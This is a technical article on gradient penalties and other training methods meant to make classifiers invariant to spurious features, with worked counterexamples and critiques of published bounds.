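# Gradient penalties and invariance to spurious features in classifiers

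## Spurious features and four meanings of invariance

A gradient penalty is a term added to a classifier's training objective to penalize large values of some derivative. Researchers have used such penalties to try to stop classifiers from relying on spurious features, such as the pasture behind a cow or the mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A classifier that relies on these features breaks down when the pasture or the scanner is different. Researchers hope to make the classifier invariant to them, but "invariant" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a classifier can satisfy one while failing another.

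A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a score $f(x)$. With two classes, written $-1$ and $+1$, the sign of the score gives the predicted label and its size gives the confidence. The function's adjustable numbers are called weights. A loss measures how badly a score fits the true label $y$. The usual choice is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows as the score moves in the direction of the wrong label. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its derivatives, one for each variable it depends on. Gradient descent trains the classifier by repeatedly computing the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights and moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

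An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the environments and minimises the average loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels to explain how this can go wrong. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in another 90% do. The animal's shape is a core feature because its link to the label stays the same across the situations of interest. The green background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but that link changes elsewhere. Pooling the two countries hides the variation in the link between cows and green, which is the only clue that distinguishes the spurious feature from the core one. Shortcuts in language models include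 a preference for option A in multiple-choice questions and a tendency to agree with the user (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*).

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard set of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with colour as a shortcut, and most later work on the subject refers to this version. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. Flipping the preliminary label with probability 25% gives the final label, which the classifier has to predict. Flipping a copy of the final label, with a probability that depends on the environment, gives the colour, which is red for 1 and green for 0. The probability of this second flip is 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test.

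The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. A rule that uses only colour is 85% accurate on the pooled training data, if the environments are of equal size, but 10% accurate at test, while a rule that uses only shape is 75% accurate on both.

The best predictor for the pooled data adds the log-odds contributions of shape and colour, because the two features are independent given the label. Matton and colleagues derive this decomposition for shortcuts of this kind in general. Shape contributes $\pm\log(0.75/0.25)\approx\pm1.1$ and colour $\pm\log(0.85/0.15)\approx\pm1.7$. When the two conflict, the predicted class follows colour. Shape affects only the confidence, which is about 94% when the features agree and 65% when they do not. Classifying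 by colour is thus the correct solution to the ERM objective here, since colour carries information about the label that shape lacks.

### Why ERM uses spurious features it does not need

That explanation does not account for the cow example. An animal's shape is enough to identify it, so a classifier could reach zero training loss without using the background, yet trained classifiers use it anyway. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the reason in tasks made as easy as possible, where the core feature completely determines the label, the spurious feature takes only two values, and the two features are independent given the label.

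Their argument is based on the margin. In a linear classifier $f(x)=w_c x_c+w_s x_s$, there is one weight for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, though the general argument allows many core features. The classifier's margin on a training example is $yf(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. Many choices of weights classify all the training data correctly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, if it runs indefinitely, converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. This classifier gives the spurious feature a nonzero weight if doing so allows smaller weights overall.

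In the simplest dataset it does not. Let $x_c=y$, and let $x_s$ be $+1$ or $-1$, usually but not always equal to $y$. Examples with $x_s=y$ require $w_c+w_s\ge1$, and examples with $x_s=-y$ require $w_c-w_s\ge1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$, however strong the correlation between $x_s$ and $y$.

The result changes when examples vary in difficulty, as real ones do. Suppose the majority group, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, contains some hard examples at $x_c=y$, while the few minority examples are all easy ones at $x_c=3y$. The conditions are now $w_c+w_s\ge1$ and $3w_c-w_s\ge1$. Setting both weights to $\tfrac12$ satisfies them with a sum of squares of $\tfrac12$, against 1 for the classifier that uses only the core feature. The max-margin classifier minimizes this sum, so it uses both features. A hard example with its spurious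 feature reversed then gets a score of exactly zero, which doesn't favor either class.

Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in MNIST and in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. The weights needed to separate the classes by core features alone grow with the number of training examples. They suspect, without proving it, that larger samples simply contain more hard cases. A small minority group is then cheap to separate, with weights of norm $\|w_{\min}\|$, and the whole dataset is expensive, with norm $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. For a spurious feature with values $\pm1$, their theorem says, informally, that

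$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|}-1.$$

As the minority group shrinks, the ratio of the norms falls towards zero and the lower bound rises towards 1. Reversing the spurious feature then reduces a margin of about 1 by about 2, which flips the prediction. When the correlation disappears, the two norms become comparable and the upper bound pushes $w_s$ towards zero.

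Slow convergence can also make a classifier rely on the spurious feature, even where the max-margin classifier ignores it. Early in training every example has roughly the same loss, so the first steps push $w_s$ in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Later steps can undo this only slowly because the gradients shrink along with the loss, and the spurious part of the score declines relative to the core part as $1/\ln t$ in training time $t$. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one, which left the geometry of the data unchanged. The networks still came to rely more on the spurious feature.

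The proofs concern linear classifiers. The phenomenon does not depend on having more weights than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input coordinates. One coordinate gave the label exactly. Another, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the second coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time. For networks with one hidden layer, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a simple spurious feature grows first, exponentially fast, and then suppresses a more complex core feature. Their main theorem requires the share of examples where the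 spurious feature disagrees with the label to approach zero as the dimension of the data grows. When that share is fixed, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the spurious one.

More data can help learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) predicts that this shift happens once the gain in prediction outweighs the extra complexity, and the networks in its experiments shifted this way on a partly synthetic benchmark. So classifiers can rely on spurious features for several reasons, and it would be surprising if one penalty addressed all of them.

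### Four meanings

Write the input as a pair $(c,s)$, with $c$ the core feature and $s$ the spurious one. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation, meaning the internal numbers that the classifier computes from the input before its last step. The four meanings are these:

- Local insensitivity: the input gradient along the spurious feature, $\partial f/\partial s$, is zero at the training points.
- Functional invariance: $f(c,s)=f(c,s')$ for every $c$ and all values $s$ and $s'$.
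- Environment invariance: the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ is the same in every environment.
- Information removal: no method can recover $s$ from $\Phi(x)$.

A function that is constant in $s$ has zero slope in $s$, so functional invariance implies local insensitivity. The converse is false. Let $c$ and $s$ both take the values $-1$ and $+1$ in training, and let $f(c,s)=c+3s-s^3$. The derivative along $s$ is $3-3s^2$, which is zero at every training point. But the score is $c+2$ when $s=1$ and $c-2$ when $s=-1$, so its sign, and therefore the predicted class, depends only on the spurious feature $s$. The score increases between $s=-1$ and $s=1$, where there are no training data.

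Functional invariance does not require information removal either. If $\Phi(x)=(c,s)$ and the last step outputs $c$, the representation contains $s$ but the output never depends on it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which a single number encodes both variables. The number starts as a random 0 or 1, and the spurious variable adds 2 when it is on. A value of 2 or 3 reveals that the variable is on, but adding 2 does not change whether the number is odd or even, so a classifier that uses only parity is functionally invariant. Trained networks do carry such unused information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks encoded properties of their input that the task did not require. A probe (a second classifier trained to read a property off the representation) recovered these properties well above chance, even when they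 were distributed as random noise.

Removing information about $s$ from a representation also does not guarantee functional invariance. Suppose the input contains $s=\pm1$ and an independent fair coin flip $u=\pm1$, and the representation is their product $us$. The product alone gives no information about $s$, because $u$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. But for any particular input, flipping $s$ while keeping $u$ fixed flips the sign of the product, which changes any output that depends on it.

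Environment invariance is a different kind of condition because it concerns the relation between the representation and the label, and does not involve $s$. In Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps only shape satisfies it, since shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. A representation that keeps only colour violates it, since colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Whether a representation satisfies the condition depends on which environments are available. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, the colour representation would satisfy the condition on those environments but still fail at test. A shape-only classifier, although functionally invariant to colour, would violate environment invariance if 25% of labels were randomly flipped in one environment and 10% in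 the other.

A model that sees only grey images satisfies three of the four meanings of invariance. Its output cannot change with colour, so it has functional invariance and local insensitivity, and with the label noise fixed at 25% it also has environment invariance. It does not achieve information removal, because shape predicts the label and the label predicts colour. A probe on the model's representation could therefore guess the colour correctly 67.5% of the time in the pooled training data. A penalty that allowed no recoverable colour information would push the model away from shape. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by reweighting the training examples until label and shortcut are unrelated, and only then penalising dependence between the representation and the shortcut. The paper shows that without the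 reweighting, the penalty reduces accuracy.

### Counterfactual invariance

In the causal literature, the concept closest to functional invariance is counterfactual invariance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to formalize a common test, which changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Let $Z$ be the variable that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have arisen had $Z$ been $z$, with all else fixed. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$, with probability one, for all $z$ and $z'$.

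Functional invariance requires the prediction to stay the same when one feature changes and the rest of the input is held fixed, whereas counterfactual invariance requires it to stay the same when $Z$ changes along with everything $Z$ causes. In Colored MNIST, the colour variable affects only the colour, so the two conditions are equivalent. They differ in an example from Veitch and colleagues, where the task is to predict whether readers find a product review helpful, and sentiment should not matter. If enthusiasm leads reviewers to write longer reviews, a counterfactually invariant classifier must ignore the extra length as well as the cheerful adjectives, even though length does make a review more helpful.

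Nobody observes both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ for the same review, so ordinary data cannot confirm the condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive a statistical consequence of it. If the label causes the text, the output must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. If the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to $Z$, the output must be independent of $Z$ across all examples. A penalty can enforce either independence, but neither is sufficient for the original condition. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a two-valued output changes when $Z$ does. In the coin example above, the product $us$ is independent of $s$ but changes every time $s$ does.

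The penalties have done better in practice than this worst case. Veitch and colleagues planted a shortcut in clothing reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", trained a language model with the penalty matched to the causal direction, and then swapped the altered words. The predicted label changed in 1.4% of cases, compared with at least 2.8% under the mismatched penalty. On unaltered reviews where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to sentiment than it was without a penalty.

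Makar and colleagues use a weaker requirement, risk invariance, under which the average loss must stay the same however the link between shortcut and label changes. Any classifier that does not rely on the shortcut meets it. On Colored MNIST, the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in all three environments, while the colour rule is wrong 10%, 20% and 90% of the time. But equal risk does not establish functional invariance. A classifier that outputs $us$ is right half the time under every such change, though its output changes with the shortcut.

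### Which meaning each penalty targets

Input-gradient penalties shrink the derivative of the output with respect to features marked as spurious. They enforce local insensitivity, although their designers want functional invariance. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and its practical form IRMv1, which penalises a gradient of each environment's loss, aim at environment invariance. They need labelled environments but no description of the spurious feature. Methods that match loss gradients between environments have the same aim, but they compare environments with one another rather than checking whether a single classifier is optimal in each. The penalty of Makar and colleagues, which aims at information removal, compares distributions of representations and involves no gradient penalty.

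## What a zero input gradient at the training points guarantees

Input-gradient penalties predate research on shortcuts. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) wanted a character recogniser whose output stays the same when the image shifts, rotates or changes size slightly. They trained the network both to match the labels and to keep the derivative of its output along each of these distortions at zero.

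For rotation, let $T_t(x)$ be the image $x$ rotated by an angle $t$, with $T_0(x)=x$. The tangent vector $v$ is the derivative of $T_t(x)$ with respect to $t$ at $t=0$, which gives how fast each pixel changes as the rotation begins. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate $\nabla f(x)\cdot v$. The penalty is $\tfrac12(\nabla f(x)\cdot v)^2$, the form given in *A Novel Representation of Neural Networks* (2016). To compute the rate, the training program multiplies $v$ by each layer's matrix of derivatives in turn. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) describes an image classifier trained this way on five distortions (two translations, two scalings and a rotation) and cites the computation required as the method's main drawback.

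At about the same time, Drucker and LeCun penalised large derivatives in every input direction, in a method called double backpropagation. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, call it the earliest attempt of its kind. Neither method was designed to address shortcuts. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a mask that marks which parts of each input should not affect the prediction.

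### The masked penalty

Let $m_{nd}$ be 1 if coordinate $d$ of training example $n$ is irrelevant, for instance a pixel in a hospital's stamp, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $\theta$ its weights. Ross and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_n\Big[-\log p_{n,y_n}+\lambda_1\sum_d\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2\Big]+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

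The first term is the usual loss, and the middle term penalises the input gradient at the marked coordinates. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that becomes important below.

Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs and leave the relevant ones alone, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They prefer a soft penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since a person's mask may be imprecise. Held-out data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data, which makes it awkward to choose the penalty weight $\lambda_1$ in the usual way, by held-out accuracy. They instead raise $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal, which happened at about 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing this value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value made the penalty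 dominate the loss and reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

Training with the penalty takes two rounds of backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, backwards from the output. The first round continues down to the input and gives the derivative for every pixel at once. The program multiplies these derivatives by the mask, squares them and adds them up to get the penalty. The penalty depends on the weights, so a second round, which runs back through the first, gives the gradient needed for training. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found that the method took 2.3 times as long as standard training on images of skin lesions.

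Ross and colleagues sum the log-probabilities before differentiating, so they need only one backward pass to the input. Penalising each class's output separately would take one pass per class. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random unit vector $u$ with one entry for each of the $C$ classes, differentiating $u\cdot f(x)$, and multiplying the squared length of the gradient by $C$. The average of this estimate over draws equals the sum of all the squared derivatives, and one draw per example worked almost as well as the exact sum.

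### Latent coordinates, concepts and words

A pixel mask can mark a stamp in the corner of a scan, but it cannot separate colour from shape in Colored MNIST, where the same pixels carry both. For features like colour, designers penalise the gradient with respect to an internal representation instead of the input. If the classifier is $f(x)=g(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the representation and $g$ is the rest of the network, they choose a direction $v$ in the representation that is supposed to track the spurious feature and penalise $(v\cdot\nabla g)^2$, evaluated at $\Phi(x)$. If $v$ is a coordinate axis, this penalises sensitivity to a single latent coordinate. According to Heo and colleagues, Stammer and colleagues argued in 2021 that people could correct scores for whole concepts more easily than scores for pixels.

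A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the loss has no gradient with respect to the tokens themselves. The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) adapts the masked penalty by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of tokens marked as spurious.

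Moving the penalty inside the network adds a condition. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}=\nabla g\cdot\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s},$$

so a zero derivative along $v$ makes the output insensitive to $s$ only if changing $s$ moves the representation along $v$. If two latent coordinates both track colour and the penalty applies to one of them, the network can read colour from the other.

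### Flat at the data, different in between

Suppose the designer has picked the right coordinate and the penalty is exactly zero. The earlier cubic example showed that the prediction can still follow the spurious feature. Recoding its two training values as $s=0$ and $s=1$ turns it into

$$f(c,s)=c-2+4(3s^2-2s^3),\qquad c=\pm1 .$$

The slope along $s$ is $24s(1-s)$, which is zero at both training values, so no training example contributes to the penalty. But the last term rises from 0 to 4 between those values, taking the score from $c-2$ to $c+2$, and the slope reaches 6 at $s=\tfrac12$.

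The cubic example generalizes to any classifier and any finite set of distinct training inputs. A sufficiently flexible function can match the classifier's output at each input and be constant in a small neighbourhood around it. This function has the same loss as the classifier and zero gradient penalty, however large $\lambda_1$ is. So the penalty alone cannot rule out any way of labelling the training data, including labelling by the shortcut. Where the penalty works in practice, something else must be stopping the network from learning these locally constant functions.

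The fundamental theorem of calculus identifies what is missing:

$$f(c,1)-f(c,0)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}(c,t)\,dt .$$

For the cubic, the integral is $\int_0^1 24t(1-t)\,dt=4$. The penalty controls the integrand only at the two endpoints, which do not affect the integral. If the slope has absolute value at most $\delta$ along the whole path, the output changes by at most $\delta$, and the predicted class cannot change unless the score was already within $\delta$ of zero. When the spurious feature covers many pixels, the same argument works along any path that changes only those pixels, but the bound becomes $\delta$ times the path's length. One path with small gradients is enough, and the images along it need not look natural.

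A bound on the second derivative limits how much the output can change between training points, without a check of the slope along the whole path. Suppose the second derivative along $s$ is at most $M$ in size, and the slope is zero at both ends of a gap of length $L$. The slope inside the gap is then at most $M$ times the distance to the nearer end, so the output changes by at most $ML^2/4$. For the cubic, $M=24$, so the bound is 6, and the actual change is 4. If the training values of $s$ divide the gap into $k$ equal parts, and the slope is zero at all of them for the same $c$, the bound falls to $ML^2/(4k)$. One more training value at $s=\tfrac12$ halves the bound to 3 and rules out the cubic. This suggests that gradient penalties are safer for features that vary continuously in the training data, such as brightness, than for a stamp that is either present or absent. Words are an extreme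 case, because a review can contain "Mexican" or "Indian" but no training text has an embedding halfway between them.

The derivative at a training point can be a poor guide to how the output changes, even close to that point. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) studies the kind of distortion that Tangent Prop was built for. Software that rotates or shifts an image has to interpolate between pixels, and the usual method puts a kink in the output at the original image. In the paper's three-pixel example, one response to a distortion of size $t$ is $0.1t$ and another is $0.1t-0.2|t|$. The second has slope $-0.1$ on one side of zero and $0.3$ on the other. These slopes average to 0.1, so both responses have the same tangent. If the margin starts at 0.12 and $t$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, the decision never flips under the first response but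 flips 30% of the time under the second.

### Smaller gradients with the same decisions

A nonzero penalty is no easier to interpret, because its size depends on the scale of the logits, the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by 10 divides every input gradient by 10 and the squared penalty by 100, but it changes no decisions because the largest logit stays the largest.

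Consider the linear classifier $f=c-2+4s$, which also follows the shortcut. Its squared slope in $s$ is 16, and the example with $c=s=1$ has a margin of 3 and a logistic loss of 0.05. Dividing $f$ by 10 reduces the squared slope to 0.16 and raises the loss to 0.55. With a penalty weight of 1, the objective for this example falls from 16.05 to 0.71, although the classifier uses the shortcut exactly as before. Rescaling is not the best possible response, since dropping $s$ would remove the penalty altogether. But where dropping $s$ reduces accuracy on the training data, shrinking the whole function removes part of the penalty without reducing accuracy. Heo and colleagues observed something like this in practice, where the penalty smoothed the whole model because lowering all the gradients also lowers the irrelevant ones.

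Which output the designer differentiates also matters. With two classes, let $f$ be the difference of the two logits, $f_s$ its slope along $s$, $p$ the predicted probability of the positive class and $p_y$ that of the correct class. The four quantities used in this literature give four penalties:

| Quantity differentiated | Squared gradient | Where it vanishes although $f_s\neq0$ |
|---|---|---|
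| Score $f$ | $f_s^2$ | Nowhere |
| Probability $p$ | $p^2(1-p)^2f_s^2$ | Far from the decision boundary |
| Sum of log-probabilities | $\tanh^2(f/2)\,f_s^2$ | On the decision boundary |
| Loss | $(1-p_y)^2f_s^2$ | Where the classifier is confident and right |

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the boundary. Their summed log-probabilities avoid this, but with two classes the penalty is zero at $s=0$, where the smallest change in $s$ can flip the decision. For the loss gradient, which Ghitu and colleagues use on text, the scaling trick works by enlarging the logits instead of shrinking them. Multiplying the logits by ten makes correct predictions more confident, and $1-p_y$ shrinks much faster than the slope grows, so the loss gradient gets smaller.

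Rescaling the logits does not change the ratio of the gradient on marked inputs to the gradient on unmarked ones. Heo and colleagues found that two trained models ranked in opposite orders on this ratio and on the raw gradient. Gradients can also shrink for reasons other than rescaling. Hoffman and colleagues cut the average size of the derivatives on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 while accuracy stayed at 99%, and their classifier also withstood larger disturbances of the image, which dividing the logits by a constant could not have achieved.

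### Why the penalty needs a smooth model

Heo and colleagues tried to prove that gradient penalties work only on smooth models. They consider regression with two inputs, where the second, $x_2$, is the shortcut. They assume that the unknown function is drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each input has a length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. They give the inverse square of the length scale a Gamma distribution with mean $a/b$, so a small $a/b$ makes smooth functions more likely. The model then learns from the usual targets and the added information that $\partial f/\partial x_2=0$ at every training point.

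According to the paper's first theorem, increasing $x_2$ by $\delta$ changes the inferred function by at least an amount proportional to $\delta a/b$, times a polynomial in the inputs. If this holds, the designer can make the function robust to $x_2$ only by making $a/b$ small. In a neural network, that also smooths the model in the core feature, because weight decay acts on both features alike.

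As stated, the theorem's inequality fails when every target is zero, because the inferred function is then zero everywhere and does not change. The proof also treats some coefficients as constants, although they depend on the length scales it averages over. The theorem is better read as a scaling argument that a zero derivative flattens the function for about one length scale around each training point, and that the function can change beyond that distance. This agrees with the $ML^2/4$ bound, which does not assume a Gaussian process.

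Heo and colleagues also consider a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the gradient along the spurious features is zero at a training point, the contributions of the units active there cancel. As $s$ changes, some units switch on and others off, and the cancellation breaks. The change in output can then grow with the size of the weights and the distance moved. (They state this as an exact rate, but the proof only gives an upper bound.)

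Two such units are enough to rebuild the counterexample. With $\phi(z)=\max(z,0)$, the function

$$8\,\phi(s-\tfrac14)-8\,\phi(s-\tfrac34)$$

is flat below $s=\tfrac14$, rises by 4, and is flat again above $s=\tfrac34$. At $s=0$ both units are off. At $s=1$ both are on and their slopes cancel. This is also a case where one can work out what weight decay does. A unit that contributes slope $r$ needs an incoming and an outgoing weight with product $r$ in size, and the smallest possible sum of their squares is $2r$. A plain ramp of slope 4 needs one unit and costs 8. A function that rises by 4 and is flat at both ends needs at least two units, each with a slope above 4, so it costs more than 16. Hiding the shortcut from the gradient penalty therefore more than doubles the bill for weight decay, and without weight decay it costs nothing.

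A small experiment by Heo and colleagues fits this account. They trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional points, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary ran vertically past every training point, as the penalty requires, but curved between the points. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

### Training on perturbed inputs

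Their alternative is to change the spurious feature during training and require the right answer anyway. The objective for one example is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+m\odot\epsilon),y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $m\odot\epsilon$ is a perturbation confined to the marked coordinates, each of which moves by at most $\kappa$. Heo and colleagues approximate the maximum in three ways. They average over random noise, search for the worst perturbation by gradient steps, or use interval bound propagation, which carries a whole range of inputs through the network and returns a range guaranteed to contain every possible output.

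In the cubic example, a radius of 1 includes the swap from $s=1$ to $s=0$. After the swap, the example with $c=1$ gets a score of $-1$, which is wrong, and a loss of 1.31, although its gradient penalty was zero before the swap.

Their second theorem bounds what this kind of training leaves over. Call an input covered if its loss is below a small threshold, and let $C$ be the largest distance, along the spurious coordinate, from any input to the nearest covered one. Then

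$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\le 2C\,\frac ab\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input to the nearest training point and $f_{\max}$ is the largest value of the function. The proof multiplies the steepest possible slope by the distance to a covered point, once for each of the two inputs. A designer can therefore reduce the bound by covering more inputs, without making the function smoother. The proof assumes that covered inputs have equal outputs, when in fact they may differ by whatever the loss threshold tolerates, so the right-hand side should contain a further small term. The theorem also takes coverage as given. It does not say that training will achieve it.

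Coverage is hard to achieve when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear regression in which $D$ irrelevant inputs each equal the target $y$, while the one relevant input equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The best weights are then $1/(D+K)$ on each irrelevant input and $K/(D+K)$ on the relevant one. With $K=10$, a single irrelevant input receives 9% of the total weight, but 100 irrelevant inputs together receive 91%, because averaging 100 noisy copies cancels most of the noise.

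They present this as a drawback of perturbation methods and recommend adding the gradient penalty to compensate. In this example, though, the gradient penalty has the same flaw. Independent noise of variance 1 on the inputs of a linear model adds exactly $\sum_d w_d^2$ to the expected squared error. This is the squared norm of the input gradient, so the two methods give the same weights. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the shortcut's share becomes $D/(D+\lambda K)$, so $\lambda$ has to grow in proportion to the number of marked inputs. An exact worst-case perturbation avoids this dilution because it moves all the copies together and shifts a linear output by $\kappa\sum_d|w_d|$, however the weight is spread. In a deep network, however, worst-case training has to search many dimensions for that perturbation and may miss it. Heo and colleagues did see a benefit in experiments from combining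 perturbations with the gradient penalty, which must come from something this linear model leaves out.

### Bounding the gradient over a region

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighbourhood of each training point. They call the method of Ross and colleagues R3, after its title, and their own R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". For one example, they minimise

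$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\| .$$

If the maximum is at most $\delta^*$, integrating the gradient along a straight line shows that changing the marked features by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta^*\epsilon$. The counterexample shows why a bound on the maximum is needed. The paper derives a looser bound, $\delta^*\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$, by claiming that a bounded gradient implies a bounded second derivative. That claim is false, since the slope of $\sin(nx)/n$ never exceeds 1 but its second derivative reaches $n$. The paper's bound still holds because it is larger than the one from integration.

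How useful the bound is depends on the radius $\epsilon$. A radius of 0.1 is enough to rule out the cubic, whose slope reaches 2.16 within that distance of either training value, but not the function built from two rectified units, which is flat up to a distance of $\tfrac14$. Covering the whole path takes a radius of $\tfrac12$ around each training point if the training data contain both $s=0$ and $s=1$ for the same $c$, and a radius of 1 if they contain only one of them. The distance also grows with the number of pixels that change. Turning a patch of 16 pixels from black to white, with pixel values between 0 and 1, covers a Euclidean distance of 4.

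No one can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations:

- Rand-R4 samples $k$ random perturbations of the marked features and keeps the worst. This costs $k$ forward and backward passes per example.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst perturbation in $k$ gradient steps, at a cost of $2k$ forward and backward passes. Like Rand-R4, it can only underestimate the maximum.
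- Cert-R4 applies interval bound propagation to the backward pass as well as the forward one. It yields a range that contains every gradient in the region, and so an upper bound. It needs only two passes of each kind, as Ghitu and colleagues calculate, but the ranges widen with depth, and they did not apply it to their two largest networks, ResNet-18 and BERT.

Of the three approximations, only Cert-R4 can support a guarantee. As the paper writes them, however, all three measure how much the gradient differs from its value at $x$, while the objective uses the size of the gradient. For the linear classifier $f=c-2+4s$, the gradient is constant, so all three quantities are zero even though the output depends heavily on $s$. A valid bound has to add the size of the gradient at $x$.

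The guarantee fails for the text version for a different reason. This version replaces spurious words with others from a list and takes the gradient at each replacement, so it checks only the endpoints of the paths between words. A network could have zero gradient at every word on the list and still give a different output for each one, as the cubic does at $s=0$ and $s=1$. Comparing the outputs before and after the replacement would test for the change directly.

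### Targeted noise in a latent space

All of these methods need somebody to mark the spurious feature. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, propose a method called SITAR that guesses it. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, supplies latent coordinates $z_1,\dots,z_m$. Its training includes a term that pushes these coordinates towards independent normal distributions, which encourages each to track a separate property of the image. SITAR computes the absolute correlation $v_j$ between each coordinate and the label, treats strongly correlated coordinates as likely shortcuts, and adds noise in proportion:

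$$\bar z_j=z_j+\alpha v_je_j,\qquad e_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy vector and also keep its output close to the one for the clean vector. With equal weights, the classifier's part of the objective is the average over the noise of

$$\ell(f(\bar z),y)+\|f(\bar z)-f(z)\|^2 .$$

Pal and colleagues show that for small noise this amounts to a gradient penalty. The derivation is short when there are two classes and a single score $f$. Write $f_j$ and $f_{jj}$ for the first and second derivatives of the score along $z_j$, and $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the derivatives of the loss with respect to the score. Expand the loss to second order in the noise. The first-order terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero, and the cross terms vanish because the noise in different coordinates is independent. What remains is half the variance of each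 coordinate's noise, $\alpha^2v_j^2$, times the second derivative of the loss along that coordinate. By the chain rule this second derivative is $\ell''f_j^2+\ell'f_{jj}$, so

$$\mathbb E\,\ell(f(\bar z),y)\approx\ell(f(z),y)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_jv_j^2\big(\ell''f_j^2+\ell'f_{jj}\big).$$

In the consistency term, the output changes by about $\sum_j\alpha v_je_jf_j$, and the average of its square is $\alpha^2\sum_jv_j^2f_j^2$. Adding the two gives

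$$\ell(f(z),y)+\alpha^2\sum_jv_j^2\Big[\big(1+\tfrac12\ell''\big)f_j^2+\tfrac12\ell'f_{jj}\Big].$$

With more classes, the Jacobian column containing every logit's derivative along $z_j$ replaces $f_j$, and the curvature term sums over the logits. In both cases, SITAR acts as an input-gradient penalty on the representation, with weight $v_j^2$ on coordinate $j$, plus a curvature term.

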